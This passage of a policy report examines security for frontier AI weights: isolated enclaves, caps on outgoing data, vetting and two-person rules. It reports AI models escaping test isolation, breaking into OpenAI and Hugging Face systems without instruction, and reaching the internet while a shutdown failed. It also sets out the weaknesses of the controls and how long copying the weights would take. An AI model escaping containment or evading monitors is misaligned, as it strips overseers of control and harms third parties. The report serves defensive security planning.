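The inner layer consists of "Weight Enclaves", which hold the weights. Only software that the company has tested and digitally signed can run there. Each enclave must fit in one building, and enclaves in different buildings can't connect directly. Staff have to carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives.

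This rule is stricter in one respect than the practice of the weapons laboratories, which send classified files to each other over encrypted fibre. It could also make training one model at several sites impractical. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that staff could carry updates between the sites once a day. They are not sure that even two encryption devices in a row would protect a long-distance link against a leading state, and they have asked for evidence that might let them relax the rule.

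The draft also calls for accelerators that hide a model's data from the host computer, encrypt what they send to each other, and detect physical tampering. No chip yet meets all these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips meet some of them, but their memory protection depends on the host computer's processor, and chipmakers generally do not promise that their chips will resist someone who can open the machine. New hardware features take years to develop, so a company that wants them in 2029 has to request them well in advance.

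### Limiting the flow of data out of an enclave

The main protection for the weights is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, so copying all of them should take too long even if nobody notices the theft. This works only if the model's useful output is much smaller than the model itself. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a company would otherwise need other controls.

Suppose 1,000 researchers outside the enclave each receive a million tokens a day from a model whose weights occupy 2 terabytes. At four bytes per token, 4 gigabytes must leave the enclave each day. A thief who used all of that capacity to remove the weights would need 500 days, or 125 days if the weights were compressed to 500 gigabytes.

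If each researcher instead directs a team of AI agents that together receive 100 million tokens a day, the enclave must let out 400 gigabytes a day. The thief could then remove the full weights in five days and the compressed version in 30 hours. The limit therefore gives the least protection to companies that use AI for most of their research, which are the companies the standard is mainly meant for.

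Thiergart and colleagues propose several ways to reduce the flow. The enclave could delete the model's reasoning and release only the final answers. If the reasoning made up nine-tenths of the text, this would raise the time needed for the full weights to leave from five days to 50. The strongest model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, for weaker models outside to carry out. Systems that need large amounts of output could move inside the enclave, though each would add software for the company to check.

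### When a company could be ready, and at what price

The task force wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to do so. That may be too late. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology's project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, says that without a change of course, AI will probably automate AI research before any company reaches level 5.

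Under this plan, a company would build suitable facilities and buy suitable hardware early, use them normally, and isolate them later. Livermore did much the same with El Capitan. The delay saves money and keeps research fast until the danger justifies the cost, but isolating the system later can't recover a model that somebody has already copied or remove an implant left during the open period. A company that might want to isolate its training should at least finish its background checks and hardware inspections beforehand, since these are hard to complete in six months.

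In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo roughly estimates that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, but he doesn't separate the cost of security from that of the data centres themselves. The chips for OpenAI's Abilene site alone were expected to cost about $40 billion, so most of his total could be what any large AI site costs.

### Should companies copy the government?

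Nevo makes the strongest case for following the weapons laboratories, proposing that the government own the secure data centres and run them through partnerships "similar to DOE national laboratories". A company would bear only part of the harm if an enemy stole or sabotaged its model, so it has too little reason to pay for protection. Spending on protection would also put it behind rivals that didn't. Public money would reduce both problems, and the government has counterintelligence files and anti-tampering technology that it doesn't normally share.

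Nevo's plan would begin with small pilot sites that run finished models but do not do the main stage of training. Venado already runs OpenAI's models in a similar way. But Nevo argues that no existing facility could both make full use of a leading AI system and defend it against the most capable states. If he is right, a company that copied today's weapons laboratories exactly would still fall short of level 5.

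Thiergart made the best case against copying the government in her 2025 talk. She said that US clearance processes are "too slow to be workable for the AI industry" and that strict compartments, which keep each group from seeing the others' work, would reduce productivity too much. She also raised the problems of foreign staff and remote sites. Her view of the companies' staff rests on informal conversations, but recent clearance times support her point about clearances.

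Another objection comes from Los Alamos. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) wrote in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that the United States had little ability to use the most powerful models for many important defence needs, mainly because it lacked computing infrastructure and its policy and procurement processes were slow. A government-owned AI site could have the same trouble if it had to buy new chips every few months.

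The draft standard copies the government's buildings and technical controls but replaces its clearances with five levels of vetting that a company can run itself. All staff would fill in a private version of the government's background questionnaire, and the company would also interview those with the most access and their references. This division seems sensible because a shielded wall works equally well for any owner, while a clearance depends partly on intelligence files that a company can't see. Thiergart and colleagues accept that private vetting may not be good enough and companies may need the government's help.

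### OpenAI takes its training offline

In early 2025, OpenAI (2025) described fairly conventional protections for its training systems and research secrets: strict access controls, break-in attempts by hired testers, and rewards for outsiders who report flaws. By the summer of 2026, it also had to protect other people's computers from its models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes tests of the models' hacking ability, for which the company had deliberately reduced their safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to target it.

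OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that monitoring tools must now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. Staff must then stop the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also separated risky work from the internet, removed shared services that an intruder might exploit, and gave fewer accounts permanent access, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

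Despite these changes, a research model gained limited internet access in September, and OpenAI paused training again, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Detection worked better than the response, as it had at Los Alamos when NADIR flagged Wen Ho Lee.

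The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reported the company's reasons as the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and the internet's security. The models now practise in offline environments, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company uses its strongest models to look for ways through the barriers.

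OpenAI has also begun to require something like accreditation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The company says it aspires to eventually make these documents as rigorous as the safety cases used in aviation or nuclear power. It reviews its own documents, whereas a federal official approves Livermore's.

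### Keeping a model in and keeping thieves out

OpenAI designed its recent isolation measures mainly to guard against models, because an AI agent with software tools can look for a way out of its computer. A weapons code can't do this, so the weapons laboratories designed their isolation to guard against people. Thiergart and colleagues say the two sets of defences substantially overlap.

| Control | Against a model | Against a thief |
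|---|---|---|
| No internet connection | Removes its easiest way out | Removes a remote hacker's easiest way in |
| Limit on outgoing data | Slows it from copying its own weights | Slows anyone from copying the weights over the network |
| Few accounts with permanent access | Leaves fewer passwords to exploit | Does the same, and limits insiders |
| Signed software only | Blocks programs it writes itself | Blocks programs a thief brings in |
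| Monitoring of the model's actions | Can reveal an attempted escape | Helps only if the thief uses the model |
| Locked racks and disabled ports | Do little | Stop simple copying by insiders |
| Background checks | Do nothing | Exclude some risky employees |

A cluster that trains models without internet access is not necessarily air-gapped. OpenAI's central halt system needs a connection to every job it can stop, and engineers may work on the cluster from office computers that are connected to the internet. A skilled hacker could try to move from one of those computers to the cluster.

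The alarms also have to be faster to stop thieves. Under the August rules, staff could take up to an hour after detection to stop a suspicious run, long enough to copy a 2-terabyte model to a fast portable drive. The later 35-second limit is much better, but it applies to stopping a model's output and would not interrupt an administrator copying files.

### What other developers have said

Anthropic adopted one of these shared controls early. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, from May 2025, it announced preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding its model weights, and a requirement that two people approve some actions. The company did not present these measures as a defence against the most capable states.

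Nevo criticised Google DeepMind because its published plans at that time included only level 2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. He also criticised OpenAI for promising no concrete security measures for similarly dangerous models. Such promises are minimums, so a company's real defences may be better, but outsiders can't check, so Nevo has good reason to want firmer commitments.

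Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed cases in which models got out of a test and reached real organisations' systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, contributed to the draft level 5 standard, but this does not commit the companies to following it.

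### Two incidents in October 2026

In October 2026, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral reported that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours. The agents reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no weights, source code or conversations. It also said Cathedral had overstated the risk.

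The result is mildly encouraging for companies that keep their weights apart from their office systems. It is only a partial test, because a foreign intelligence service would have kept trying after it got in, and it is unclear how hard Cathedral tried to reach anything more valuable. An air gap around the training cluster would not have prevented this intrusion, since a company's payroll and messaging systems have to stay connected.

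The information the agents found could still help someone steal model weights. A foreign intelligence service choosing whom to recruit could use internal messages to learn which employees handle the most valuable model, and salary records to guess who might accept a bribe.

The other incident was the arrest of the OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, according to TechSpot. If the accusation is true, an employee tried to take secrets that no network control protects. The draft standard bans unauthorised microphones and requires soundproof walls, but only in areas where staff can reach protected information over the network. An ordinary conference room would be outside those areas, so executives would have to discuss training methods in a protected room.

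### Would isolation slow research too much?

The draft standard only partly fits Nevo's view that the strictest rules would affect small groups. Most experiments would run outside the Weight Enclaves, where researchers could try new code quickly. But every computer on the wider air-gapped network must also be in a protected room, and only people with the highest of the five vetting levels, which is meant for the few who look after the weights, may enter without an escort.

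A company with 200 other researchers on the network would therefore have to vet them all to the same level or escort them all day, which would take 40 escorts at one for every five researchers. The task force will probably have to relax this rule, perhaps by allowing a lower level of vetting in offices without access to an enclave.

Researchers who study a model's internal workings would have the hardest time. They need direct access to the weights, so their experiments have to run inside an enclave, where the draft forbids writing and running code interactively. A researcher who normally changes a line, looks at the result and changes another would have to get each version tested and signed before running it there.

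eWeek reports that OpenAI's new safeguards add about 20 per cent to the computing needed during development. At that rate, a site the size of Abilene would need about 80,000 more accelerators to do the same work. Much of this overhead comes from monitoring, which inspects every token the models produce in the work the safeguards cover, so the figure is a poor guide to the overhead of disconnecting a cluster.

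The transition also delayed research. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, although neither stopped all of the company's research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that many other jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to secured environments, with safety work going first. A company that builds isolated environments before it needs them could avoid most of these delays.

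### Products that need a connection

The draft standard does not cover models that customers use over the internet. The public cannot reach anything on its isolated network, and "deployment" means use by the company's own staff and AI agents. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could serve a model at all under level 5 rules.

Thiergart's task force expects that as AI takes over more of the research, companies will earn more from using their best models internally than from selling access to them. A company may then not need many customers for its strongest model, and could keep it in-house and sell a weaker one.

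Keeping all models isolated would be difficult for AI developers at present. They depend on customers and investors who expect the newest model, and a company that withheld its own would lose business to competitors that didn't. Isolation could still protect a model during the months before its release, when it may be well ahead of anything a rival can buy. A company could also keep some internal models isolated permanently, such as those it uses to design the next generation.

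### Insiders and self-approval

Because vetting at private companies is weak, the draft standard relies on two-person rules to guard against insiders. At least one of the most thoroughly vetted employees would have to approve any operation on the weights. This would make it much harder for someone like Lee to act alone, but it would not stop two employees who worked together, or one who persuaded a colleague to approve a request without checking it.

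Thiergart also wants companies to treat AI models as a new kind of insider. A model that writes code, reviews other people's changes and runs experiments may have more access than most employees. Companies should be reluctant to let one model approve another's request, since two copies of a model may share a fault. She doubts that any system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but thinks strong barriers could give people time to find a better solution.

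The weakest part of the draft may be its approval system, under which a company's own chief security officer or site manager would certify its protected rooms. *Open Questions*, a list published with the draft, includes the question of whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Los Alamos had government approval in 2006 and still missed an unlocked rack and several unlisted scanners. A company officer whose employer loses money with each day of delay might be even less likely to find such problems.

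As a better check, Nevo suggests that government hackers attack important AI systems every quarter, sometimes with an employee's login details, and that the company be required to fix any critical weakness quickly. A company could arrange a smaller version without waiting for Congress. It would hire outside testers, give them an ordinary engineer's account and badge, and ask them to try to leave the building with a harmless file the size of its best model.
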